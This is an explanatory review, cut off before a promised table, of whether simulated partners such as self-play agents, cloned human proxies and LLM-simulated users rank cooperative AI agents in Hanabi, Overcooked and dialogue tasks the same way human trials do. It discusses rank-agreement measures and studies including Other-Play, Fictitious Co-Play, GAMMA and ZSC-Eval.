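# Do simulated partners rank cooperative AI agents the way people do?

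## Simulated partners, human trials and what it means for two rankings to agree

A coordinating agent is an AI agent that shares a goal with a partner and succeeds only if their actions fit together. Examples include a program that plays a cooperative card game with a person and a language assistant that changes a flight booking while the customer answers its questions. The most direct test of such an agent is a human trial, in which people play or work with it. Human trials are slow, expensive and hard to repeat under the same conditions, so developers do most of their testing with simulated partners, programs that take the place of the person. For example, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ran 10,000 games of the card game Hanabi for every pair of agents they compared. Their human trial had only 20 people, recruited from a board game club, who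 each played one game with each of two agents.

Developers run these tests mainly to choose between agents. A cheap test with a simulated partner is enough for this if it ranks the agents in the same order as people would, even when its scores are off. If the rankings differ, a developer may release the wrong agent and couldn't tell from the simulated results alone.

### Why an agent has no score of its own

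In chess or poker it makes sense, at least roughly, to speak of how good a player is. This is because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains, an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy (one that neither side can improve on alone) in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss is guaranteed a minimum result against any opponent. Cooperative games don't offer that guarantee. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, an agent expects 8 points because it counts on the human to choose the best branch, and gets 1 when the human errs.

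Two agents can also fail together when neither makes a mistake. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each must swerve to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass and the team scores 1. Otherwise they collide and the team scores 0. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses swerving robots to explain a problem with self-play training, in which an agent practises only with a copy of itself. By chance, one training run settles on left and another on right. Each robot gets a perfect score with its own copy, but a left-swerving robot and a right-swerving robot always collide. Across many independently trained robots, about half of all meetings end in a crash.

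Swerving left and swerving right are conventions, which are ways to coordinate that work only if both partners follow the same one. If nine in ten people in a town swerve right, the right-swerving robot scores 0.9 with them and the left-swerving robot scores 0.1, although a self-play test rates the two robots equal. In a town where nine in ten people swerve left, the scores are reversed. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions, and the policy that scores highest with a given partner is called the best response to that partner. Always swerving right is the best response to people in the first town but the worst policy in the second.

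Some notation makes the usual tests easier to tell apart. Write V(i, j) for the average team score when agent i plays with agent j. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, restate the standard definitions in these terms:

- The self-play score is V(i, i), the score of an agent with a copy of itself, averaged over the agents that a training method produces.
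- The intra-algorithm cross-play score is V(i, j) where i and j come from separate runs of the same training method.
- The inter-algorithm cross-play score is V(i, j) where j comes from a different method.

A human trial estimates V(i, h) averaged over people h. The question is whether agents keep the same ranking when a program replaces h.

Different simulated partners can even rank the same agents differently. In a game that Hu and colleagues built, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play training settles on one of the nine at random, so agents from separate runs usually pull different levers. Hu and colleagues' own method, Other-Play, shuffles the nine interchangeable levers for the partner during training. Pulling any of the nine then scores little on average, so the agent learns to pull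 the 0.9 lever. When each agent plays with its own copy, the self-play agent beats the Other-Play agent, 1 to 0.9. When each plays with an agent from another run of the same method, the Other-Play agent wins, 0.9 to an average of 0.11. If the test partners are all self-play agents, the Other-Play agent scores 0 and comes last.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen, and researchers mostly use a simplified version built by Carroll and colleagues. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players the same 20-point reward, and the team score is the total in a fixed time, which was 400 timesteps in the original experiments. At each step a player can move in four directions, stand still or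 interact with whatever is in front of it. The difficulty comes from the floor plan. In a layout called Cramped Room, the players keep getting in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither player can reach everything, so nobody can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is more efficient than carrying them around it, but it works only if the partner is there to pick them up.

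Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who see their partners' cards but never their own. Each of the deck's five colours has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, for 50 cards in total. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one per hint and gets one back for each discard or completed stack. Three wrong plays end the game. Each card on a stack is worth one point, for a maximum of 25, though some shuffles make 25 impossible. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card that matters. Good players therefore rely on conventions that give hints more than their literal meaning. One self-play agent that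 Hu and colleagues examined hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The published rules give a score of 0 after three wrong plays, but Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points, so average scores from different papers are not always comparable.

### What can stand in for a person

The easiest simulated partner to obtain is a copy of the agent, but the corridor example shows how little it can reveal. Separately trained agents are a harder test. Researchers usually run one training program several times from different random starting points, called seeds, and let every resulting agent play with every other. The scores form a grid with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. A large gap between the two averages is a sign that the agents rely on private conventions. In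 2020, Hu and colleagues measured 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play for SAD, then a leading Hanabi method. They called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for an agent's potential with people, reasoning that agents that cannot coordinate with others from the same training program are unlikely to coordinate with anyone else.

Changing only the seed seems to be an adequate way to test how agents play with other programs, at least for one method in one game. In practice, different teams would write their own versions of a method, so Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied details of the training code for Other-Play. They used the Yokai Learning Environment, a recent alternative to Hanabi, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.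 This result may not extend to human partners, because a whole family of agents can share a convention that no human follows.

Partners built by other methods add variety, but the result then depends on which methods are in the pool. Of the eight Hanabi agents that Siu and colleagues (2025) later tested with people, OBL4 had the highest self-play score, 24.17, but came fourth in inter-algorithm cross-play with 13.54, behind an Other-Play agent with 16.40.

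Some test partners follow hand-written rules. A simple Hanabi program plays a card if the available information shows that it is playable, and otherwise hints at playable cards in its partner's hand. More elaborate programs encode conventions that people commonly use. Anyone can read the rules to see why a program made a particular move. However, each program has one fixed style, unlike a group of people, who play in many different styles.

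A human proxy is a simulated partner fitted to recorded human behaviour. The standard technique is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning on recordings of people playing to train a model to predict the action a person would take in each situation. During a test, the model plays the actions it predicts. The known weakness is that a small early error can lead the clone into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it predicts poorly. Some of Carroll and colleagues' clones repeatedly walked into their partner until a special rule forced a random move. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, start from a clone and improve it with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with a penalty for drifting from the human data. This extra training cannot supply behaviour missing from the recordings. Siu and colleagues (2025)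 point out that records of people playing with people probably miss what happens when a person loses trust in a partner halfway through a game and changes strategy.

For assistants that work through conversation, the simulated partner is usually another language model told to act as a customer or client. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs for these models, writing the user's side of the conversation and rating the assistant afterwards. An assistant's score also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues (2026) kept the assistant fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of the same simulator family.

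### Level, order and preference

People who ask whether a simulator is "accurate" may mean any of three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether the simulator predicts the level of performance, such as how many points a human team will score or how often a customer will get what they came for. Users simulated by language models are poor predictors of this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, which pushed success rates above those with real people.

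Simulated partners can also agree with people on the order of the agents, even when the scores differ. A simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score gets the level wrong but still ranks the agents perfectly. Hu and colleagues' small human trial from 2020 gives a real example. Their best self-play agent scored about 21 in cross-play, and agents trained with Other-Play and a helper task averaged about 22. With people, the self-play agent scored 9.15 and the chosen Other-Play agent scored 15.75. The cross-play scores were far too high for both and understated the gap between them, but they put the two in the right order. This is weak evidence, since a random guess would order two agents correctly half the time.

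The remaining question is which partner people say they prefer. Researchers measure this separately from the team score, with ratings or a direct comparison. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked participants "Which agent did you prefer playing with?" on a seven-point scale, alongside questions about trust and how well they understood each agent. Most simulated partners in games cannot answer such a question. A clone of a Hanabi player only outputs moves, so predicting preference from it requires assuming that people prefer the partner they score more points with. Language models can fill in a questionnaire, but in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison their ratings were more favourable than those of real users.

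A simulator's likeness to people is separate from all three and does not establish any of them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, scored six simulated users on how well they recovered a reference ranking of agents and how closely they resembled the real users they stood for. The simulator that best recovered the ranking was not the one that most resembled real users.

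### Measuring whether two rankings agree

The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n agents by human-trial score and again by simulated score, take the difference d between each agent's two ranks, and compute

r_s = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The formula assumes no agents tie. If some do, each tied agent gets the average of the ranks they would together occupy, and r_s is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

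Pairwise agreement, the share of agent pairs that both tests put in the same order, is easier to interpret. Random ordering gives about one half. Spearman's measure squares d, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones, whereas pairwise agreement counts each reversed pair once.

Neither measure gives special weight to the top of the list, where a developer makes the choice, but selection regret does. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning similarly must choose among trained policies from recorded data before running any of them. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on healthcare settings, defines regret as the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the candidate with the highest estimate. Here the true value is the human-trial score, so selection regret is the number of points a developer loses by choosing the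 agent that the simulator ranks first.

An invented example with four agents and two simulators shows how far the measures can diverge.

| Agent | Human trial | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 180 | 135 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 150 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 110 | 95 |

Simulator X swaps A and B but ranks the other two agents correctly. Its squared rank differences sum to 2, so r_s = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and five of the six pairs agree. Simulator Y ranks A first but reverses the order of the other three. Its squared differences sum to 8, so r_s = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2, and only three of the six pairs agree. X looks much better on both measures, but a developer who relies on it picks B and loses 40 points, barely less than the average loss of 42.5 from picking an agent at random. Relying on Y leads the developer to pick A and lose nothing. Y's scores are also closer to the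 human scores, with an average error of 20 points against 62.5 for X.

The example does not show that Y is the better simulator, since Y may have ranked A first by luck. X's correlation could also be luck, since four of the 24 possible orders of four agents reach an r_s of 0.8 or more. What a developer needs from a ranking also depends on what they will do with it. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier paper on the same selection problem, reports regret for a shortlist, which is the loss that remains after trying the top k candidates for real and keeping the best. If the developer tests simulator X's top two agents, B and A, in a human trial and keeps A, the regret falls from 40 to zero.

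## Overcooked, 2019 to 2024: testing agents with a clone of human players

When Carroll and colleagues published their version of Overcooked in 2019, they also built a clone of human players, the kind of proxy researchers still use to test agents in the game. They paired several agents with the clone and then had real people play with three of those agents. Their study was therefore an early test of whether such a clone ranks agents the way people do.

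### Building the proxy

Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them playing together for about 1,200 timesteps. They threw out unfinished games and those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which was 220 points in Cramped Room. This left between 12 and 17 games for each of the five layouts.

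The researchers split each layout's games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each group. Agents could practise with the first clone, called BC. The researchers kept the second, called H_Proxy, for testing only, because an agent that practised with its test partner could score well by learning that partner's habits without getting any better at playing with people.

Each clone bases its predictions on 64 hand-picked features of the kitchen, such as the distance to the nearest onion and whether a pot is ready. The researchers trained five versions of each clone and chose one BC and one H_Proxy by hand so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher. They did this because H_Proxy was supposed to represent a person, and a model of a person usually plays a bit worse than the person does.

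When paired with copies of themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in the layouts Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages (where each player is better placed for a different job) and Coordination Ring (where the players circulate around a loop and can block each other). They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

### The agents

The main comparison involved four agents that learned by reinforcement learning:

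- The self-play agent practised only with its own copy.
- The population-trained agent came from a group of three that practised with each other. At intervals, the training program replaced the worst of the three with a copy of the best and slightly changed its training settings.
- The clone-trained agent practised with BC.
- The "gold standard" agent practised with H_Proxy, the same partner it would meet in the test.

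The gold standard agent's score estimates what a best response to the proxy would achieve, so it serves as a ceiling for the other agents rather than a fair comparison. Carroll and colleagues also tested BC as an agent, to see how well plain imitation would do.

In most layouts, an agent that started training with a competent clone as its partner never learned to play well and let the clone earn the points alone. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. In Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone, they used the clone from the start.

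### The order with the proxy and with people

The self-play and population-trained agents scored higher with copies of themselves than the gold standard agent did with the proxy, but they struggled to match BC with the proxy as their partner. The clone-trained agent outscored both of them when paired with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard.

The failures had visible causes. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. If its partner filled the bottom pot, the agent still waited for soup at the top one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction around the loop, and they kept colliding with partners who went the other way.

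Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk for the human trial. Each person played all five layouts with only one type of agent (self-play, population-trained or clone-trained). The outcome was the team score. The table compares how good the clones were in each layout with how well the clone-trained agent did with people.

| Layout | Clones paired with themselves | Clone-trained agent with people |
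|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | About as good as an average person | Ahead of both rivals |
| Asymmetric Advantages | About as good as an average person | Ahead of both rivals, at least from one of the two starting positions |
| Coordination Ring | About as good as an average person | Ahead of both rivals |
| Forced Coordination | Much worse | About level with the better rival |
| Counter Circuit | Much worse | About level with the better rival |

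Across all five layouts, the clone-trained agent's leads over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) were statistically significant. The agent that did best with the proxy also did best with people, and this agreement was clearest in the layouts where the clones played well.

This is limited evidence. With only three agents, a simulator that ordered them at random would have picked the right winner a third of the time. (ZSC-Eval, a later Overcooked benchmark, has five, which allows a proper rank correlation.) The agents also differed slightly between the two tests, because the researchers improved the training settings after the human trial and reran only the simulations.

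The result also depends partly on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before their main analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, possibly to see what would make it fail. With all the games included, the clone-trained agent still beat the population-trained agent, but its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Some real users will also test a new partner's limits, and a proxy fitted to reasonably competent pairs of people was probably never trained on such behavior.

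The gaps between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues describe the human result as showing the same pattern "though less strongly", and suspect that this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-trained agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when a person was standing in the way. People could work this out and move, but H_Proxy cannot learn during a game, so it could not adjust to an agent's rigid habits. This adaptation helps rigid agents more than flexible ones, which narrows the gap.

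The clone-trained agent's model of its partner was also much less accurate for real people than for the proxy, but it was still better than the self-play agent's implicit assumption that its partner would act as it did. A rough model of people was enough to identify the best of three agents, but it overstated that agent's advantage.

An experiment with planning agents shows how much an agent's score can depend on the exact clone it plans for. These agents searched ahead for good moves instead of learning by trial and error, and the search was computationally feasible in only two layouts. A planner that knew H_Proxy's behaviour exactly did well with it. A planner that assumed its partner was BC, the other clone made from the same set of recordings, often got stuck in a loop with H_Proxy and scored little or nothing for the rest of the game. The researchers had made all the players deterministic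 to keep the search manageable, so nothing broke the loop once it started.

Even if the proxy ranks the three agents correctly, the best of them may still be a poor partner. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes what happens when a person plays with the agents that Carroll's team released, including the human-aware one. If the person does something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents stop making progress even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout. They may stand in a corner or keep putting down and picking up the same onion.

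### Fictitious Co-Play: a better agent without human data

The 2019 results suggested that an agent needs human data to play well with people. In 2021, results from a method called Fictitious Co-Play suggested otherwise. Its developers trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saved three snapshots of each, taken before training, about halfway through and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all these snapshots as partners. The new agent encountered a range of conventions and skill levels, but its training used no human data.

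The developers compared the Fictitious Co-Play agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that practised together, and a clone-trained agent. They made new clones from five human games per layout and, as in 2019, used half the data for a training partner and half for a proxy for human players. They tested every agent with the proxy, with 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, network design and amount of training, and with a group of untrained agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest with all three in every layout.

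Practising with the snapshots greatly improved the agent's scores. Paired with the proxy, the agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game of 540 timesteps, while a version that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With untrained partners, the agent averaged 8.6 soups and the other version 1.0.

The human trial was larger and better designed than the one in 2019. The developers recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method and earned 10 cents for each dish served. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

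The Fictitious Co-Play agent again scored highest, significantly ahead of all three rivals. It also beat the version without early snapshots, as it had with the proxy. The clone-trained and population-trained agents did not differ significantly, and the self-play agent scored below both. The Fictitious Co-Play agent may have done best because it divided its work almost evenly between the two pots, as people did. The other agents relied heavily on one pot, which had also hurt the self-play agent in 2019.

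People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of its rivals, although its advantage over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047). They clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one (p = 0.003), even though their teams delivered similar numbers of soups with both. Even perfect predictions of the human teams' scores would not have revealed this preference.

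This result supports proxy testing more strongly than the 2019 study did. The same agent won with the proxy and with people, even though the proxy test favoured the clone-trained agent, which had practised with a clone made from the other half of the same human recordings. The winner had seen no human data.

### Practising with a copy of the test

That advantage can be large enough to change the ranking. Ordonez (2022), in *Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration*, a student research paper from Delft University of Technology, reproduced Fictitious Co-Play in Cramped Room on a single consumer graphics card. When paired with Carroll's H_Proxy, the Fictitious Co-Play agent did slightly better than the self-play and population-trained agents but worse than the clone-trained agent. Ordonez attributed the clone-trained agent's lead to its practice with a clone very similar to the proxy.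 The small scale of the training could also explain the result, since the Fictitious Co-Play agent's scores varied widely between seeds, and the study had no human trial to settle the question.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, treat this as a flaw in the test. They argue that agents trained with one human proxy can easily exploit a test that uses another, and that the resulting score does not indicate how well they would do with people. They therefore left clone-trained agents out of their main proxy comparison and evaluated them only in a human trial.

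Splitting the human recordings does not prevent the problem. BC and H_Proxy learned from different games, but they have the same features, network design and gaps in their data, and the same rule that gets a clone moving again after three timesteps in the same position. An agent that practises with BC could learn to stay put in a narrow passage until this rule makes its partner move. This would work just as well with H_Proxy, but there is no reason to expect it to work with a person. Holding out some of the games therefore tests only whether an agent can cope with a new clone, which is much easier than coping with a new kind of partner.

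Liang and colleagues also tested the clone-trained agent and their own best agent, GAMMA-HA, with a held-out human proxy. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA-HA learned faster with the proxy but did not end up with a higher score. With people in the same layout, GAMMA-HA scored 91.1 and the clone-trained agent scored 53.5. A developer relying on the final proxy scores would have had no reason to prefer GAMMA-HA, and could have picked an agent that scored more than 37 points lower with people.

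### What happened with people

Liang and colleagues introduced GAMMA, which trains a generative model on recorded games played by people or simulated agents. The model generates new partners that resemble the recorded players but have their own styles of play, and the agent practises with a new one in each game. GAMMA-HA uses both kinds of recordings and steers the model towards partners that resemble people.

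The human trial had 80 participants from Prolific, who played one-minute games with nine types of agent in random order. It used Counter Circuit and a new layout, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The simulated populations came from Fictitious Co-Play and two later methods, MEP and CoMeDi. MEP rewards a population for varied behaviour, and CoMeDi searches for agents that coordinate badly with each other, so that they cover different conventions. The table gives the average team scores.

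| Agent | Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA-HA | Generated from MEP and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| MEP + GAMMA | Generated from MEP games | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| MEP | MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| CoMeDi + GAMMA | Generated from CoMeDi games | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Clone-trained + GAMMA | Generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Fictitious Co-Play + GAMMA | Generated from Fictitious Co-Play games | 57.9 | 65.4 |
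| CoMeDi | CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Clone-trained | One clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |

The clone-trained agent came eighth of nine in Counter Circuit and third in Multi-strategy Counter, where it beat all three of the older methods that use simulated populations. It scored lower than GAMMA-HA there, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Leaving such agents out of the proxy test avoids a misleading score, but the test then cannot evaluate an agent that may be one of the best available.

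The agents' ranking with human partners changed considerably between the two layouts, and the Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.58. Since a human trial in one kitchen only moderately predicts a human trial in another, a proxy test in one kitchen should not be expected to give a general ranking of agents either.

The table also reverses one of the main results from 2021, because the clone-trained agent beat Fictitious Co-Play in both layouts, by 27 points in Counter Circuit and 51 in Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues used 8 self-play agents for Fictitious Co-Play, where the original used 32, and they wrote their own training code. The smaller population probably explains only part of the difference, because in the original experiments an agent trained with 8 partners still delivered 9.1 soups with the proxy, compared with 10.6 for one trained with 32. The results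 of both human trials can be correct for the agents they tested, but neither trial is enough to conclude that Fictitious Co-Play beats clone-trained agents in general.

The proxy predicted results with people better for agents trained with simulated populations. Adding GAMMA to each of the three population methods gave an equal or higher score with the proxy in every layout. With people, it gave a higher average score in all six comparisons, although the improvement for MEP in Counter Circuit could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Liang and colleagues report that the gains were larger with people than in simulation. In 2019 the gaps had been smaller with people, so no simple correction seems able to convert differences in proxy scores into differences in human scores.

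Tests with simulated partners also predicted a poor result with people in an earlier round of the project. One version of GAMMA-HA, with the whole generative model retrained on human games, scored 91.8 with people in Counter Circuit but 34.1 in Multi-strategy Counter. It had also done poorly with simulated partners. Liang and colleagues blamed a shortage of human data and later reduced the problem by keeping the retrained model closer to the original.

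People's ratings mostly followed the team scores. However, CoMeDi got high ratings in Counter Circuit despite a middling score. In Multi-strategy Counter, people rated the clone-trained agent lower than the version with GAMMA, even though the clone-trained agent scored about eight points more. One participant complained that the clone-trained agent "did everything by himself" and ignored the onions left on the counter for it, behaviour that can achieve a good team score while making the partner feel useless.

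### The proxy since 2024

Researchers have continued to use cloned proxies, usually alongside a human trial. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, likewise used the proxy to test only agents trained with simulated partners, and included a clone-trained agent only in a trial with 40 people. Their new agent, GOAT, practises with generated partners chosen to expose its weaknesses. With the proxy, it significantly outscored all four rivals in both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. With people, it had a clear lead in Multi-strategy Counter, but in Counter Circuit its lead over GAMMA was not significant and may have been due to chance. Choosing the agent that scored best with the proxy would still have been safe in both layouts.

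Conversely, agents that tie when tested with a proxy can score differently with people. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) compares HA², an agent built around a division of the task that people would recognise, with results from other Overcooked papers. When paired with a human proxy, HA² tied for first place, but with people it scored more than 23% higher than every other agent. This comparison is weaker than a single trial because the human scores come from different studies, and some of the 23% could reflect differences between their participants.

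The most recent example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues' *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), tested CECP, an agent trained with many partners in computer-generated kitchens. CECP had the highest average score with a cloned proxy across the five original layouts, none of which it had seen in training. It also scored highest with 73 people, who each played with six agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit and rated CECP as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. None of the rival agents had trained with a clone of human players, so the study did not test the proxy on the kind of agent for which its scores are most likely to be misleading.

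## ZSC-Eval: five Overcooked agents ranked by people and by three kinds of simulated partner

Most studies that test Overcooked agents with both a clone and people focus on which agent came first, not on how well the two full rankings agree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this agreement for five agents in two kitchens in *ZSC-Eval*. (ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training.) They ranked the agents by team score with people and with each of three kinds of simulated partner: a human proxy, a set of self-play agents, and a new set of partners built without human data. They concluded that the new partners came closest to the human ranking. The study appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, and its agents use methods from 2023 or earlier.

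### Building partners from rewards

People have different habits in a kitchen. One person might keep fetching onions, while another never touches the plates. Wang and colleagues assume that a reward function can describe each habit, and they train a partner on each function.

They start with a list of game events, such as taking a plate, putting an ingredient in a pot or standing still. Each event has a few possible weights. For taking a plate from the dispenser, these are −20, 0 and 10. A random draw of weights, with at most three that are not zero, produces the reward for one partner:

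r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w · φ(s, a)

Here r is the game's own reward when the players take actions a in situation s, φ records which of the listed events happen at that step, and w is the list of weights. A partner with a weight of −20 for plates loses 20 points each time it takes one, as much as a delivered soup normally earns, so it tends to leave the plates to its teammate. The formula includes the game's own reward to discourage the partner from sabotaging the team.

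The partner then trains by reinforcement learning alongside a teammate that receives only the ordinary game reward. The teammate learns to score as much as it can with this partner, so its play approximates the best response to the partner. The researchers discarded any pair that could not deliver a soup. They generated up to 194 candidate partners per layout.

Many of these candidates require much the same thing from a teammate. A partner that stands in a corner and one that wanders around empty-handed behave differently, but both leave the teammate to cook alone. A test full of such partners would mainly reward agents good at cooking alone. Wang and colleagues therefore select partners whose best responses differ, even if another set would look more varied.

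ZSC-Eval counts how often each event happens when best response i plays with its partner, and records the counts as a vector θ_i. The dot products of these vectors form a matrix, K_ij = θ_i · θ_j. The score of any subset of partners is the determinant of the rows and columns of K for those partners, which equals the squared volume of the shape their vectors span. It is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions, and zero when one of them is a linear combination of the others.

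Suppose there are only two events, fetching plates and fetching onions, and three best responses with counts of (4, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 4). The determinant for the first two is 16 × 17 − 16² = 16. For the first and third it is 16 × 16 − 0² = 256. The rule therefore selects one partner that needs a plate fetcher and one that needs an onion fetcher, and skips the near-duplicate.

There are too many candidates to check every subset, so the program draws subsets at random, with larger determinants more likely, and keeps the best one it finds. To include less skilled partners, the researchers then add earlier snapshots of the chosen partners, taken when the pair scored about half as much in training. Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two layouts in the human trial, each had 20 test partners.

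None of these partners is a model of a person. The researchers wrote the list of events by hand, and they acknowledge that it may not represent everything real partners do. The partners may still be useful in Overcooked, because they can create unfamiliar situations without acting like people. *OvercookedV2* describes an experiment in which agents also trained on situations that an unknown partner might cause. The results suggest that most failures with new partners in the original game come from unfamiliar situations rather than deeper coordination problems. Such partners would probably help less in a game such as Hanabi, where partners have to share conventions.

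### Comparing an agent with the best response

Raw scores with such different partners are hard to combine, because even an ideal teammate earns little with a poor cook. Wang and colleagues use a ratio called best-response proximity, or BR-Prox. In the notation from the first section, where V is the average team score,

BR-Prox(agent, partner) = V(agent, partner) / V(best response, partner).

A value of 0.6 means the agent earned 60% of what the best response earned with the same partner. The overall figure is the average of the results after excluding the highest and lowest quarters.

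Ranking agents by BR-Prox instead of raw scores can change the order. In an invented example, the best response earns 40 points with a slow partner and 200 with a skilled one. Agent P earns 40 and 120, and agent Q earns 10 and 180. Q has the higher average score, 95 against 80. But as ratios to the best response's scores, P's results are 1.0 and 0.6, averaging 0.8, while Q's are 0.25 and 0.9, averaging 0.575. BR-Prox ranks P first because it gives the slow partner as much weight as the skilled one.

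BR-Prox depends on how well the best response was trained. If training did not produce a good teammate for some partner, every agent's ratio with that partner will be too high. Nobody can compute the best response to a real person, so a ranking from a human trial has to use raw team scores.

### The trial with people

Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university's internal platform and kept 145 valid records. The participants were between 18 and 35 years old, and 70 of them had played the commercial Overcooked game. Each person played a one-minute game with each of seven agents in both layouts, 14 games in total. The order of layouts and agents was random, and the agents looked the same except for the colour of their chef's hats. Unlike in the 2019 study, everyone played with every agent, so no agent could benefit from being assigned better players.

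The published comparison of rankings covers five of the seven agents. Three of them use methods from the earlier studies: self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP. The other two methods are new here:

- The HSP agent (Hidden-Utility Self-Play) practised with partners that had hidden preferences for certain game events.
- The COLE agent (Cooperative Open-ended Learning) developed over many generations, with each new version practising mostly with earlier versions that were hard to work with.

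The human trial also included agents trained with two other methods, TrajeDi and E3T, but they do not appear in the comparison. Leaving them out makes it easier to match the human ranking by chance, since five agents can be ordered in 120 ways and seven in 5,040.

The table gives each agent's rank, with 1 for the best, and the Spearman correlation with the human ranking.

| Layout | Partner | Correlation | MEP | HSP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play |
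|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Human proxy | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | People | | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | ZSC-Eval partners | 1.00 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Human proxy | 0.60 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Self-play agents | 0.10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

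Wang and colleagues describe the ZSC-Eval and human results as highly similar. The evidence that ZSC-Eval's partners are better than a human proxy comes only from Counter Circuit, because in Coordination Ring the partners and the proxy produced the same ranking.

### How much of the agreement could be luck

With five agents, a correlation of 0.90 or better is fairly unlikely to arise by chance. Only five of the 120 possible orders (about 4%) reach it. These are the human order and the four that swap two neighbouring agents in it.

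However, the self-play agent came last with people and with every kind of simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that self-play agents do poorly with new partners, so a developer learns little from a test that ranks one last. Including this agent still raises every correlation in the table. The next table leaves it out and compares the four remaining agents, which form six pairs.

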